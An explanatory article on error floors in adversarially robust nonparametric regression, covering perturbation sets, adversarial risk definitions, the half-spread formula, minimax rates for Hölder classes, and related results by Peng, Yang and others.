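# Error floors in adversarially robust estimation: how the set of allowed perturbations limits accuracy

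## What is a perturbation set, and how is error measured under it?

In statistics and machine learning, adversarially robust estimation deals with prediction when an adversary may tamper with the inputs. After a learner fits a predictor to data, the adversary changes the inputs slightly, choosing the changes that do the most harm. Interest grew in the early 2010s, when researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make accurate image classifiers fail. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, cite a later experiment in which altering a single pixel was enough. The OECD, summarising a US government report on such attacks, also lists failures outside the laboratory, including systems that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs.

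Most research in the field develops attacks or defences, but some theoretical work examines how accurate any predictor could be, regardless of its design or the amount of training data. The adversary may still be able to force some error on even the best predictor. This error is the floor, and it depends on how the adversary is allowed to change an input.

### The data and the attack

Nonparametric regression is a convenient place to study the problem. The learner wants to estimate an unknown function f without assuming a formula for it, and has n training pairs, each of which satisfies

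Y = f(X) + ξ.

Here X is a point with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and ξ is random noise that averages to zero at every value of X. Papers often assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that very large values are no more common than under a normal distribution. They also often assume that the density of X stays between two positive constants over the whole cube, so that no region lacks data. The learner builds a predictor g from these clean pairs.

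The adversary acts afterwards, when a new input x arrives. It replaces x with some x' from a set A(x), called the perturbation set, and the predictor returns g(x'). The perturbation set lies inside the cube and contains x itself, so the adversary may leave the input unchanged.

The standard example is the l_p ball of radius ρ, which contains every x' whose distance from x is at most ρ in the l_p norm. For p = 2 this is Euclidean distance, and the ball is a disc in two dimensions. For p = ∞ each coordinate may move by up to ρ independently, so the ball is a square in two dimensions; in an image, every pixel may become slightly lighter or darker. For p = 1 the absolute changes in the coordinates may sum to at most ρ. Often the adversary can apply the same shifts at every point, and then A(x) is x + Δ for one fixed set Δ, without the points that fall outside the cube. Δ could also be a shape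 other than a ball, such as a short line segment if the adversary can tamper with only one coordinate.

The perturbation size r is the largest Euclidean distance between an input and a permitted perturbation of it. For an l_2 ball, r is the radius. For an l_∞ ball of radius ρ in d dimensions, r is ρ√d, so an adversary who may move each of 100 coordinates by up to 0.01 has r = 0.1. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, instead measure the perturbation set Δ by the distance between its two farthest points, which is 2r for a Euclidean ball centred at zero.

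An adversary could also corrupt the training data from which the learner builds g. Practitioners call this poisoning, and they call altering new inputs evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US government report mentioned above (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they occur, from training to deployment. The two attacks also differ mathematically. In poisoning, the adversary controls some fraction ε of the training pairs, and the new input can arrive intact. In evasion, all the training pairs are clean, but the adversary may alter any new input. Peng and Yang caution that results and proof techniques for poisoned data may not carry over to attacks on new inputs.

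### Which answer counts as correct

In this setting, the adversary changes the input from x to x', but the correct answer remains f(x). The error at x' is therefore the gap between the estimate g(x') and f(x). Whether an error floor exists depends on this choice of definition.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that papers on classification were using the same words for different quantities. Some compared the predictor's output at x' with its output at x ("prediction change"). Others compared it with the truth at x ("corrupted instance") or at x' ("error region"). Diochnos and colleagues argued for the error-region definition as the general default because it is the only one that guarantees the predictor has misclassified x'. Under that definition, the true function never makes a mistake, however far the adversary moves the input, so there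 is no floor. The same holds in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), which counts a change as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged.

The regression theory uses the corrupted-instance comparison. This suits cases where the recorded input changes but the thing it describes does not. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, and a patient's risk does not change because a clerk mistyped a blood pressure. The comparison is a poor fit when the change is real. If the patient's blood pressure has actually risen, the correct prediction has changed too, and f(x') is the better reference. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) also gives a practical argument for the corrupted-instance comparison, which is that the altered point usually has no label, so the error-region quantity cannot be computed.

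### Two ways to add up the error

The adversarial sup-norm risk takes the worst case over everything except the training sample:

E [ sup over x, sup over x' in A(x), of |g(x') − f(x)| ].

E is the average over possible training samples, and "sup" is the largest value (or the limit of the largest values). This risk is small only if g is accurate at every input under every allowed alteration.

The adversarial L_q risk averages over new inputs as well:

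E [ sup over X' in A(X) of |g(X') − f(X)|^q ],

with q at least 1. Nature draws X at random, and the adversary then picks the worst X' near it. The usual choice is q = 2, squared error, which Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, and Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, both adopt. No root follows the averaging, so a constant error of 0.05 gives an L_2 risk of 0.0025. If A(x) contains only x, both formulas reduce to the ordinary risks of statistics.

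The L_q version is less strict than the sup-norm version but still much stricter than ordinary average error. Peng and Yang illustrate this with the function f = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1. Take a predictor that returns 0 everywhere except at about exp(n) evenly spaced points, where it returns some other value, say 1. Its ordinary squared error is zero, because a random input never lands exactly on one of those points. Yet an adversary who can move the input by only r = exp(−n) can always reach one of them, so the adversarial L_2 risk is 1 for every n. Good average accuracy therefore does not by itself guarantee good adversarial accuracy.

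Both risks compare g(x') with f(x) rather than with the noisy outcome Y. For fixed x and x', the squared difference between g(x') and Y, averaged over the noise, is (g(x') − f(x))² plus the noise variance, which the adversary cannot influence. So the L_2 risk describes an adversary who knows f and g but cannot foresee the noise. A more powerful adversary might see Y before choosing x'. Peng and Yang point out that the expected absolute error then exceeds the adversarial L_1 risk by at most the average size of the noise. They also relate their risk to the objective of TRADES, a widely used method for training robust predictors. That objective adds the ordinary error to the change in the predictor's own output under attack. With squared loss, equal weights and the noise variance subtracted from the objective, the adversarial L_2 risk lies between one fifth of the objective and twice the objective.

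Classification needs a slightly different formula because a label is either right or wrong. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) defines the risk as the probability that some x' in the ball around X receives a label other than Y. A small shift can therefore turn a correctly classified point into an error, but only if a decision boundary passes through the ball.

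### A worked example

Let f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the adversary shift an input by up to r = 0.05 in either direction, within the interval. Suppose the learner knows f exactly and uses g = f. At x = 0.50 the adversary can present 0.55, so the predictor returns 0.55 when the right answer is 0.50, an error of 0.05. The adversary can force the same error at every x, including the endpoints, where it can shift the input in only one direction. The true function therefore has a sup-norm risk of 0.05 and an L_2 risk of 0.0025, even with no noise and no shortage of data. Choosing another rule does not help in the middle of the interval, because an input of 0.55 may have started anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60.

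In the easiest form of the learning problem, the learner knows that f is a line of slope 1 and must estimate only its height, from n observations with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The fitted line is then too high or too low by about 0.2/√n, and the adversary chooses the direction of perturbation that makes the error larger.

| Observations n | Typical error without an adversary | Worst error with shifts up to 0.05 |
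| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0502 |

### Minimax risk and what a rate leaves out

A single line is too easy a test of an estimator. Without an adversary, the rule "return x" is perfect for this f even though it uses no data, but it is useless for most other functions. Statisticians therefore fix a class of functions and judge an estimator by its largest risk over the class. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve. Finding it requires exhibiting an estimator that achieves this risk and proving that no estimator can do better.

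Exact minimax risks are rarely known, so results usually give the order of the risk, also called its rate. A risk is of order n^(−2/3) if, for all large enough n, it lies between c·n^(−2/3) and C·n^(−2/3), where c and C are positive constants that do not depend on n. At this rate, eight times as much data should cut the error to about a quarter, but the rate alone does not determine whether the error falls from 4 to 1 or from 0.004 to 0.001.

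Those constants can matter a great deal. In the bounds of Hou and colleagues, they depend on the smoothness of the function, the dimension, the noise level and a cap on the size of the function. In Peng and Yang's sup-norm paper, one term has a factor that they bound by a constant times d^(k/2), where d is the number of input coordinates and k is the order of the highest derivative in their smoothness condition. With d = 100 and k = 2, that bound allows a factor of 100 that a reader looking only at the powers of n and r would miss. A rate is therefore good evidence about how the error responds to more data or a stronger adversary, but poor evidence about the error of a particular system at a particular n.

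### How fast the function may change

The remaining ingredient is the class of functions. An adversary who can move the input by r does little damage if f barely changes over that distance, so the class has to limit how fast f can change. The usual limit is Hölder smoothness, with a parameter β. For β up to 1, it requires that

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ C‖x − z‖^β

for all x and z, with one constant C for the whole class.

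The curve √x is an example with β = 1/2. It is vertical at zero, and moving the input from 0 to 0.01 moves the value from 0 to 0.1, ten times as far. A cone standing on its tip is an example with β = 1. It has a sharp point, but its sides have a fixed slope, so a step of 0.01 changes the height by at most 0.01 times that slope. Peng and Yang use a square-root surface and a cone of this kind in their simulations.

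When β > 1, the condition applies to the derivatives. Let k be the largest whole number strictly below β. The function must have derivatives up to order k, and those of order k must satisfy the inequality above with exponent β − k. For β = 2, this means the slope can change by at most a constant times the distance between two points. For example, the function that is 0 up to x = 1/2 and (x − 1/2)² afterwards meets this condition. Its slope grows steadily from zero after x = 1/2, although its curvature jumps there.

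The definition also requires f and all its derivatives up to order k to stay below the constant C in absolute value. Without this bound, a class with β above 1 would not limit how far an adversary could move the function's value. For example, the function 1000x has a constant slope, so it would meet the β = 2 condition on slopes with any constant, but a shift of 0.05 changes its value by 50. The sup-norm paper of Peng and Yang states only the condition on the highest derivatives, so its class includes lines of any steepness when β is above 1. The class in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* also bounds the lower derivatives.

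A high β makes a function easier to estimate from n noisy observations, but even with those bounds, the function need not be flat. The line f(x) = x has derivatives of every order, and shifting x by 0.05 still changes its value by 0.05. The adversarial risk therefore depends on smoothness, sample size and perturbation size, and the central question is which part of that risk shrinks as n grows.

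## Why does error remain even when the true function is known?

Suppose the learner knows f exactly, so neither noise nor a shortage of data matters. The predictor still receives only the altered input x'. Several original inputs could have led to that x', and their correct answers may differ, but the predictor can return only one number. In their sup-norm paper, Peng and Yang derived an exact formula for the error floor from this observation.

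### The half-spread formula

The sup-norm loss of a predictor g starts from the original input and then lets the adversary move it:

sup over x, sup over x' in x + Δ, of |g(x') − f(x)|,

where all points stay inside the unit cube. In this order it is hard to see what g should return, because its value at a single x' affects the error at many different x. Peng and Yang therefore reverse the order. The adversary can turn x into x' exactly when x' − x is one of the shifts in Δ. In other words, x must lie in x' − Δ, the set of all points x' − δ with δ in Δ. Whichever point comes first, the loss runs over the same pairs, so it also equals

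sup over x', sup over x in x' − Δ, of |g(x') − f(x)|.

Now the learner can solve a separate small problem at each x'. Let M and m be the largest and smallest values of f on x' − Δ. If g returns v at x', the worst error there is the distance from v to whichever of M and m is farther away, which is

|v − (M + m)/2| + (M − m)/2.

The choice of v affects only the first term, and that term is zero when v is the midpoint of M and m. Half the spread remains whatever the learner does. The adversary looks for the x' where the spread is largest, so

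floor = ½ · sup over x' of (M − m).

The predictor that returns the midpoint at every x' reaches this floor, but other predictors sometimes do too. At an x' where the spread is below its maximum, the output can differ slightly from the midpoint without raising the overall worst-case error.

The formula does not depend on n or the noise, and it holds even if f is discontinuous. Randomising the output does not reduce the error, provided the adversary knows the output's distribution but not the value drawn. The average absolute error of a random output is at least the absolute error of its average, so the learner can do as well by returning the average, a fixed value to which the formula applies. A learner who does not know f can use an estimate of f in the midpoint formula, which adds an error that depends on the data.

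The true function is often not the best predictor. The adversary may leave an input unchanged, so x' itself belongs to x' − Δ, and f(x') lies between m and M. The worst error of g = f is therefore at most M − m, which is twice the floor, and it can reach that bound.

### Three functions on an interval

Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an adversary can shift each one by up to r = 0.02 in either direction. If the altered input is x', the original lies between x' − 0.02 and x' + 0.02.

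| Function f | Altered input with the largest spread | Largest spread | Floor | Worst error if g = f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | any from 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| √x | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.141 |
| 0 below 1/2, 1 from 1/2 on | within 0.02 of 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the line, the true function happens to be optimal, because in the middle of the interval f(x') is already the midpoint.

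For the square root, the possible correct answers are most spread out at x' = 0.02. The original input may have been anything from 0 to 0.04, with correct answers from 0 to 0.2, so the best output is 0.1, which is wrong by at most 0.1. The true function returns √0.02, about 0.141, which is wrong by 0.141 if the original input was 0. The half-spread is much smaller over most of the interval, only about 0.014 at x' = 0.5, but the sup-norm measures the largest error, which for this function always occurs near zero. In general the floor for √x is √(r/2), where r is the largest allowed shift. Reducing r to a quarter therefore only halves the floor, so shifts of up to 0.005 still give a floor of 0.05.

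Both results attain a general upper bound on the floor. If f satisfies the Hölder condition with constant C and exponent β up to 1, its values over x' − Δ differ by at most C times the diameter of Δ raised to the power β, and the floor is at most half of that. Peng and Yang state the case β = 1. Here the diameter is 0.04, so with C = 1 the bound is 0.02 for the line (β = 1) and 0.1 for the square root (β = 1/2).

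No such bound holds when f jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2. For any r above zero, an input close enough to 1/2 could have come from either side, so the correct answer could be 0 or 1. The best output is 1/2, which makes the floor 0.5. The floor drops to zero only at r = 0. Peng and Yang remark that the floor of a discontinuous function can shrink to zero only if the adversary can make no shift at all. In several dimensions, this is true only if the adversary can move inputs across the jump. For example, if f jumps as the first coordinate passes 1/2 and does not depend on the second, an adversary who can change only the second coordinate forces no error.

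### A known bias costs nothing

Suppose the adversary can only push inputs upwards, by anything from 0 to 0.04, like an applicant who may overstate an income but would never understate it. If f(x) = x and the predictor receives 0.50, the original input was between 0.46 and 0.50. A predictor that returns 0.50 can be wrong by 0.04, but one that returns 0.48 is wrong by at most 0.02. This is the same error floor as for shifts of up to 0.02 in either direction.

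Adding the same amount c to every perturbation in Δ turns x' − Δ into (x' − c) − Δ. The learner can undo this shift by evaluating the old midpoint predictor at x' − c instead of x'. If the perturbations range from 0 to 2r, the learner subtracts r from every input, and the remaining uncertainty runs from −r to r.

On an interval, the two floors are equal for every f, because each subinterval of length 2r appears in both problems and the shorter subintervals near the ends lie inside longer ones. In a cube, this holds only away from the boundary. Near the boundary, shifting Δ can change which sets of original inputs the learner has to consider together, so a function that varies sharply along one face of the cube may have different floors in the two problems.

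The error therefore depends on the spread of the perturbation set, not on its distance from zero. The upward-only adversary has perturbation size r = 0.04 and the two-way adversary has r = 0.02, but both sets have diameter 0.04. This is a reason to measure Δ by its diameter, as Peng and Yang do in the sup-norm paper. Since Δ contains the zero shift, its diameter is always between r and 2r, so using the diameter instead of r changes constants but not rates.

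Undoing the shift requires knowing it. In the example, a learner who wrongly assumes shifts of up to 0.02 in both directions returns 0.50 and can be wrong by 0.04. Peng and Yang list this dependence on Δ as a limitation of the estimators they build from the midpoint formula.

### The jump under squared loss

The jump has an error floor of 0.5 in sup-norm because the sup-norm counts an error fully even if it occurs at almost no inputs. Average squared error gives a very different result. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, let f jump from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and let r be at most 1/4. Consider the predictor that returns 1/2 for inputs within r of the jump and the value of f elsewhere.

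The adversary can move X into the strip around the jump only if X starts within 2r of the jump, which happens with probability 4r. The squared error is then 1/4. All other inputs receive the correct answer because the adversary cannot move them into the strip. The average squared error is therefore 4r × 1/4 = r.

No predictor g can do better. For any point s in the strip, the adversary can reach s from s − r, where the correct answer is 0, and from s + r, where it is 1. The squared errors for these two original inputs are at least g(s)² and (1 − g(s))², which always add up to at least 1/2. The strip has length 2r, so the total error is at least 2r × 1/2 = r.

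For r = 0.02, the average squared floor is thus 0.02. The true function has a risk of 0.04 because its error is 1 whenever X starts within r of the jump. If r shrinks to 0.0001, the average squared floor falls to 0.0001, but the sup-norm floor is still 0.5. Even on average, a jump has a higher floor than a smooth function. The line f(x) = x has an average squared floor of about r², or 0.0004 at r = 0.02, which is a fiftieth of the jump's.

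The half-spread formula does not hold in general for average error. Average error is computed by averaging over X after the adversary has chosen a perturbation for each value of X, so the learner can no longer treat each x' as a separate problem. The calculation is still easy at the jump because only two correct answers are possible there.

### If the input really changed

All of these floors assume that f(x) is still the correct answer after the adversary replaces x with x'. The main objection is that the correct answer should be f(x'), as in the error-region definition. Under that definition there is no floor, because an estimator that knows f can output f(x').

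Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make this objection for classifiers that output label probabilities. The usual robust error compares the predicted probabilities at x' with the true ones at x. Under that measure the true probabilities are not optimal, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox. They propose comparing with the true probabilities at x' instead, a measure called the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. In a toy problem with one input coordinate and 60,000 training pairs, they trained a small neural network on each measure. Only the network trained with SCORE converged to the true probabilities, apart from a small gap that they attribute to its limited capacity.

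In regression under the sup-norm, this change of definition removes the adversary along with the floor. Every x' is also a possible original input, so the worst value of |g(x') − f(x')| is just the ordinary sup-norm error of g. Under average error the adversary keeps some influence, because it can still move X to a nearby point where g is a poor estimate of f. The risk becomes

E [ sup over X' in A(X) of |g(X') − f(X')|^q ].

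This local uniform error is zero when g = f, so all of it is estimation error. Peng and Yang use it with q = 2 as a building block in their paper on interpolation and call it the localized sup-norm risk.

The two definitions differ by at most the amount f changes within the perturbation set. Pang and colleagues prove this for any distance between probabilities that obeys the triangle inequality. Let C be the average, over original inputs x, of the largest distance between the true probabilities at x and at an allowed x'. Then, for any model, the usual robust error and SCORE differ by at most C. Peng and Yang, in their paper on average error, use a similar split for regression. For squared error, the risk measured against f(x) is at most twice the local uniform error plus twice the average of the largest squared change in f.

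If f does change within the allowed shifts, a learner can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Pang and colleagues observed this during training in a version of their toy problem where C was about 0.12. The usual robust error and SCORE both fell for roughly the first 100 steps. Once the robust error had dropped below about 0.12, it kept falling while SCORE began to rise, as the network became flatter than the true function. The midpoint predictor for √x also beats the true function on only one measure. With shifts of up to 0.02, its worst error against f(x) is 0.1, compared with 0.141 for the true function. Measured against f(x'), the true function has no error, but the midpoint predictor returns 0.071 at x' = 0, where the correct value is 0.

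Comparing a prediction with f(x), the original correct label, can be a harsher test than comparing it with the altered input's correct label, but it can also be more lenient. In an example from Diochnos and colleagues, inputs are strings of random bits, and the correct label is 1 only if certain bits are all on. Suppose the true rule requires 5 particular bits and a learned rule requires 50, including those 5. By their formulas, an adversary must flip about 25 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, and nearly as many to make that output differ from the original correct label. But the adversary needs at most 6 flips on average to make the learned rule mislabel the altered string, because it only has to turn on the 5 bits in the true rule. The correct label then becomes 1, while the learned rule still returns 0. Comparing with f(x) misses this error because the original correct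 label was also 0.

Whether to compare the prediction with f(x) or f(x') therefore depends, as with the blood pressure reading, on whether only the record has changed or the patient has too. Comparing with f(x') is also right when the population shifts but the link between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. Peng and Yang describe such models, in which the adversary changes the distribution of X and the outcome is then drawn for the new input. When only the record is wrong, the floor comes from lost information about x, not from the definition of error. Knowing f does not restore that information. Only more evidence about x, such as a second measurement, would help.

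In intermediate cases, the answer moves only part of the way to f(x'). *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) allows for these cases by defining the adversary's options as a region of input–output pairs, so the output may change along with the input. According to the paper, such regions in practice often allow only the input to change.

### When the choice makes no difference

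If f is constant on every perturbation set, then f(x') = f(x) and the objection does not apply. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that under this condition the true function is optimal for both the ordinary and the robust loss. The half-spread formula likewise gives an error floor of zero, since the spread is zero everywhere. Work on label-preserving attacks in classification relies on a similar condition.

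For regression on a cube, only a constant function meets this condition if the adversary can move every input a little in every direction. A chain of small steps then connects any two points, and f must take the same value at each step. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the same point about classification, where the task would be trivial if labels never changed within any neighbourhood of a connected domain. A function that varies can meet the condition only if there are gaps between groups of inputs that the adversary cannot cross.

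### Comparing with the observed outcome

A third option is to compare g(x') with the noisy outcome Y. This suits cases where the adversary knows the outcome before it acts, as in tests on labelled data where it uses the label to choose the alteration. Without noise, Y equals f(x), so this is the same as comparing g(x') with f(x).

Noise lets an adversary who sees Y add more to the squared error than the shifts alone would. Suppose that f(x) = x, g = f, shifts are at most 0.02, and the noise is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. Away from the ends of the interval, an adversary who cannot see the noise causes an average squared error of 0.0404, of which 0.04 comes from the noise and 0.0004 from the shifts. An adversary who sees Y always moves the input in the direction that adds to the noise. The absolute error is then always 0.22 and the squared error 0.0484, so the adversary adds 0.0084,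 which is 21 times as much. Seeing Y makes a proportionally smaller difference to the absolute error. Its average of 0.22 is the adversarial L_1 risk of 0.02 plus the average absolute noise of 0.2, which is the most that Peng and Yang's bound permits.

The TRADES training objective has two terms. One measures how much the predictor's output changes when the input is perturbed. This term doesn't involve the true answer, and a predictor that always returns the same value would make it zero. The other term is the ordinary error against Y at the unaltered input, which keeps such a predictor from being a good solution.

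Even so, Peng and Yang prove that the objective, with the noise variance subtracted as before, stays within constant factors of the adversarial L_2 risk. The error g(X') − f(X) is the sum of the output change g(X') − g(X) and the ordinary error g(X) − f(X). The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so the adversarial risk is at most twice the objective. The adversarial risk is also at least the ordinary squared error, because the adversary may leave the input unchanged, and at least a quarter of the average largest squared output change, because two outputs far apart cannot both be close to f(X). Adding one fifth of the first lower bound to four fifths of the second shows that the adversarial risk is at least one fifth of the objective.

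TRADES therefore has a floor too. For the unit jump with r = 0.02, every predictor has an adversarial L_2 risk of at least 0.02, so the objective minus the noise variance is at least 0.01. Pang and colleagues prove a similar relation for classifiers. They show that if the output change has weight w ≥ 1, the TRADES error lies between the usual robust error and 1 + 2w times that error, for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

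Pang and colleagues' own training method still compares predictions with f(x). Minimising SCORE directly would require knowing how the true label probabilities change with the input, which nobody knows for real images. They instead minimise the usual kind of robust error with a different measure of distance, and rely on the bound with C to limit SCORE. Their models ranked near the top of a public robustness leaderboard in 2022, but this is better evidence for the measure of distance than for f(x') as the correct answer.

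## How does the floor combine with the error from limited data?

Under sup-norm error, the floor and the error from limited data add up, at least to within a factor of two. In their sup-norm paper, Peng and Yang proved that for any class of regression functions

minimax adversarial risk ≍ ordinary minimax risk + largest floor in the class,

where ≍ means "is of the same order as". The ordinary minimax risk is the minimax sup-norm risk without an adversary. It depends on the noise, on the number of observations and on where they fall. The largest floor depends only on the functions in the class and on the set of shifts Δ. The two terms can therefore be worked out separately, and for many classes statisticians found the ordinary minimax risk decades ago.

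The theorem assumes that the adversary can choose from the same closed set Δ of shifts at every input and that Δ includes the zero shift. It makes no assumption about smoothness or noise, which affect the result only through the two terms on the right-hand side.

### Bounds for a single function

The theorem rests on two inequalities that hold for each f separately. Whatever predictor g the learner fits,

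adversarial risk of g ≥ the larger of the ordinary risk of g and the floor of f.

The other inequality concerns one particular predictor, the plug-in estimator, which the learner builds in two steps:

1. Fit an estimate f̂ to the training data by an ordinary method, ignoring the adversary.
2. When an input x' arrives, find the largest and smallest values of f̂ on x' − Δ (within the cube) and return their midpoint.

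Step 2 is the midpoint formula for a known function, with f̂ in place of f. For this estimator,

adversarial risk of the plug-in ≤ ordinary risk of f̂ + floor of f.

Neither inequality hides a constant.

The lower bound has a short proof. The adversary may leave every input unchanged, so the worst error under attack is at least the worst error without an attack. It is also at least the floor, because the floor applies to every function the learner could fit, even a g chosen with knowledge of f. Both bounds hold for every training sample, so they also hold on average.

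For the upper bound, suppose that f̂ is wrong by at most e at every point of the cube. For an altered input x', let M and m again be the largest and smallest values of f on x' − Δ. On that set f̂ is never more than e above f, so its largest value is at most M + e. Where f is at or near M, f̂ is at most e lower, so its largest value is also at least M − e. The estimated maximum is therefore within e of M, and by the same argument the estimated minimum is within e of m. The midpoint of the two estimates is then within e of the true midpoint, which is itself wrong by at most (M − m)/2. The total error at x' is at most e + (M − m)/2, and (M − m)/2 never exceeds the floor. Averaging e over training samples gives the ordinary risk of f̂.

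The argument works for a Δ of any shape and for a discontinuous f̂, but it requires a bound on the error at every point. If f̂ were accurate only on average, the maximum could fall at points where f̂ is far too high.

Take f(x) = √x with shifts of up to 0.02, where the floor is 0.1, and suppose f̂ is within 0.01 of f everywhere. At x' = 0.02 the true extremes are 0 and 0.2. The extremes of f̂ are within 0.01 of these, so the plug-in returns a value between 0.09 and 0.11, and its error is at most 0.11. A computer may not find the extremes of f̂ exactly, particularly in many dimensions. If the search falls short of each extreme by at most η, the output changes by at most η/2.

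### From one function to a class

Taking the worst f on each side of the inequalities gives

larger of the two terms ≤ minimax adversarial risk ≤ sum of the two terms,

where the terms are the ordinary minimax risk and the largest floor. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so this determines the answer to within a factor of two. If the ordinary minimax risk is 0.05 and the largest floor is 0.1, the minimax adversarial risk is between 0.1 and 0.15. If more data cut the ordinary risk to 0.001, it is between 0.1 and 0.101. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the same half-the-sum form for classifiers.

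The function with the largest floor may not be the one that is hardest to estimate from limited data. This does not weaken the lower bound, because an estimator's worst-case risk is at least as large as its risk on either function.

No sharper bound can hold for every class, because the combined error can lie at either end of the range. In the earlier example of a line with slope 1 and unknown height, the combined error equals the sum, because the adversary can always push the input in the direction that adds to the error in the height.

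For functions that jump from 0 to 1 at an unknown point, the ordinary minimax risk is 0.5, because observations at random inputs never locate the jump exactly. The floor is also 0.5, so the sum is 1. But a predictor that always returns 1/2 is never wrong by more than 0.5, with or without an adversary, so here the minimax adversarial risk equals the larger term.

### What the midpoint step gains

If Δ stays fixed and the ordinary risk of f̂ tends to zero as n grows, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the floor, so the plug-in estimator's adversarial risk tends to the exact floor, including its constant. For √x with shifts of up to 0.02, this risk tends to 0.1. At every n, the plug-in estimator's excess adversarial risk is at most the ordinary risk of f̂. Likewise, if the ordinary minimax risk over a class tends to zero, the minimax adversarial risk tends to the largest floor in the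 class.

The inequality in the first version of the paper, from October 2024, was too weak to show this. Peng and Yang had bounded the plug-in's risk by the ordinary risk plus three times the floor, which is enough for the rate but would allow a limit of 0.3 for √x. The May 2025 revision and the version accepted by *Statistica Sinica* both have the constant 1 instead of 3.

A learner could skip step 2 and return f̂(x'). This is within e of f(x'), which differs from the true value by at most twice the floor, so the risk is at most the ordinary risk plus twice the floor. An ordinary estimator with the best sup-norm rate on clean inputs therefore keeps the best rate under attack, even if the learner knows nothing about the adversary. With plenty of data, the midpoint step can at best halve the error. It reduces the limit from 0.141 to 0.1 for √x and doesn't reduce it for a straight line.

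Step 2 also requires the learner to know Δ, and a wrong guess can reduce this gain. If the learner uses a set that is too large, the risk is at most the ordinary risk plus the floor for that larger set, because the larger set allows everything the real adversary can do. If the set is too small but still contains the zero shift, the output lies between m and M, up to the error e. The risk is then at most the ordinary risk plus twice the true floor, which is the same guarantee as without Step 2. Peng and Yang later constructed a different estimator that reaches the best sup-norm rate for smooth functions without knowing r or β.

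### The rate for Hölder functions

For functions of Hölder smoothness β in d dimensions, the theorem gives a minimax adversarial risk of order

(log n / n)^(β/(2β+d)) + r^min(1, β).

As is usual in nonparametric regression, the density of X must lie between two positive constants, and the noise must be Gaussian and independent of X. Δ must also contain the line segment between its two farthest points, as every l_p ball does.

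The first term is the ordinary minimax risk, which Stone established in 1982. It comes from a tradeoff in how widely to average. Suppose the learner divides the domain into small windows of width h and fits a constant in each, or a polynomial if β is above 1. The fit misses variation in f of order h^β. Each window holds about n·h^d observations, so noise adds a typical error of about 1/√(n·h^d). The sup-norm measures the largest error over all windows, which raises the noise error by a factor of about √(log n). The two errors balance when h is (log n / n)^(1/(2β+d)), and the resulting error, h^β, is the first term.

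The second term is the largest floor. For β up to 1, the Hölder condition limits it to order r^β, and functions such as x₁^β, where x₁ is the first coordinate, reach that order near zero. For β above 1, the floor is of order r, because even very smooth functions can have a slope. Peng and Yang use a multiple of exp(x₁ − 1) as their example.

The table gives both terms for d = 2 and r = 0.02. All constants are set to 1, so the numbers show a pattern and are not predictions.

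| Smoothness β | Floor term | Estimation term, n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 100,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.141 | 0.312 | 0.155 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.097 | 0.024 | 0.006 |

Raising β from 1/2 to 1 reduces both terms. Raising it from 1 to 2 reduces only the estimation term.

For β above 1, the formula fails for the class that the sup-norm paper defines, because that class contains the line a·x for every slope a. The slope does not affect the error of a least-squares fit to clean data. But when shifts of up to r are allowed in either direction, the floor of a·x is a·r. Since a can be arbitrarily large, the largest floor in the class and the minimax adversarial risk are both infinite for every r above zero.

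Peng and Yang's proof has a gap. They approximate f near a point by its Taylor polynomial, the polynomial with the same derivatives there, and the Hölder condition controls the approximation error. But to bound how much the polynomial itself changes, they assume that the lower derivatives are bounded, which does not follow from their definition. The gap does not affect the general theorem or the rate for β up to 1.

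Peng and Yang's later paper on average error repairs the result by proving the same sup-norm rate for a narrower class, in which f and its lower derivatives are also bounded. They also allow sub-Gaussian noise and perturbation sets that vary between inputs. The adversary must always be able to shift inputs by an amount proportional to r along some fixed direction, except where the edge of the cube prevents it.

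### Simulations

Peng and Yang tested the plug-in estimator on simulated data with inputs drawn uniformly from the unit square. They used samples of 200 and 500 observations with normal noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. They varied r, which sets the size of the shifts, from 0 to 0.1. The floors in the table follow from the half-spread formula at r = 0.05.

| Case | Function | Allowed shifts (first, second coordinate) | Floor at r = 0.05 |
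| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | √(x₁x₂) | up to r, up to r | 0.158 |
| 2 | distance from the centre of the square (a cone) | up to r, up to r | 0.071 |
| 3 | √x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.5 | up to 4r, up to r/4 | 0.317 |
| 4 | √x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.5 | up to r/4, up to 4r | 0.099 |

Peng and Yang compared three estimators. The baseline was local linear regression, which fits a plane to the observations near each point. The second added a ridge penalty, which shrinks the slopes of the local planes. They treat this method as an approximation to adversarial training. The third was the plug-in, with the baseline as f̂ and the true Δ in step 2. They repeated each experiment 100 times and evaluated the loss at 100 random points in each repetition.

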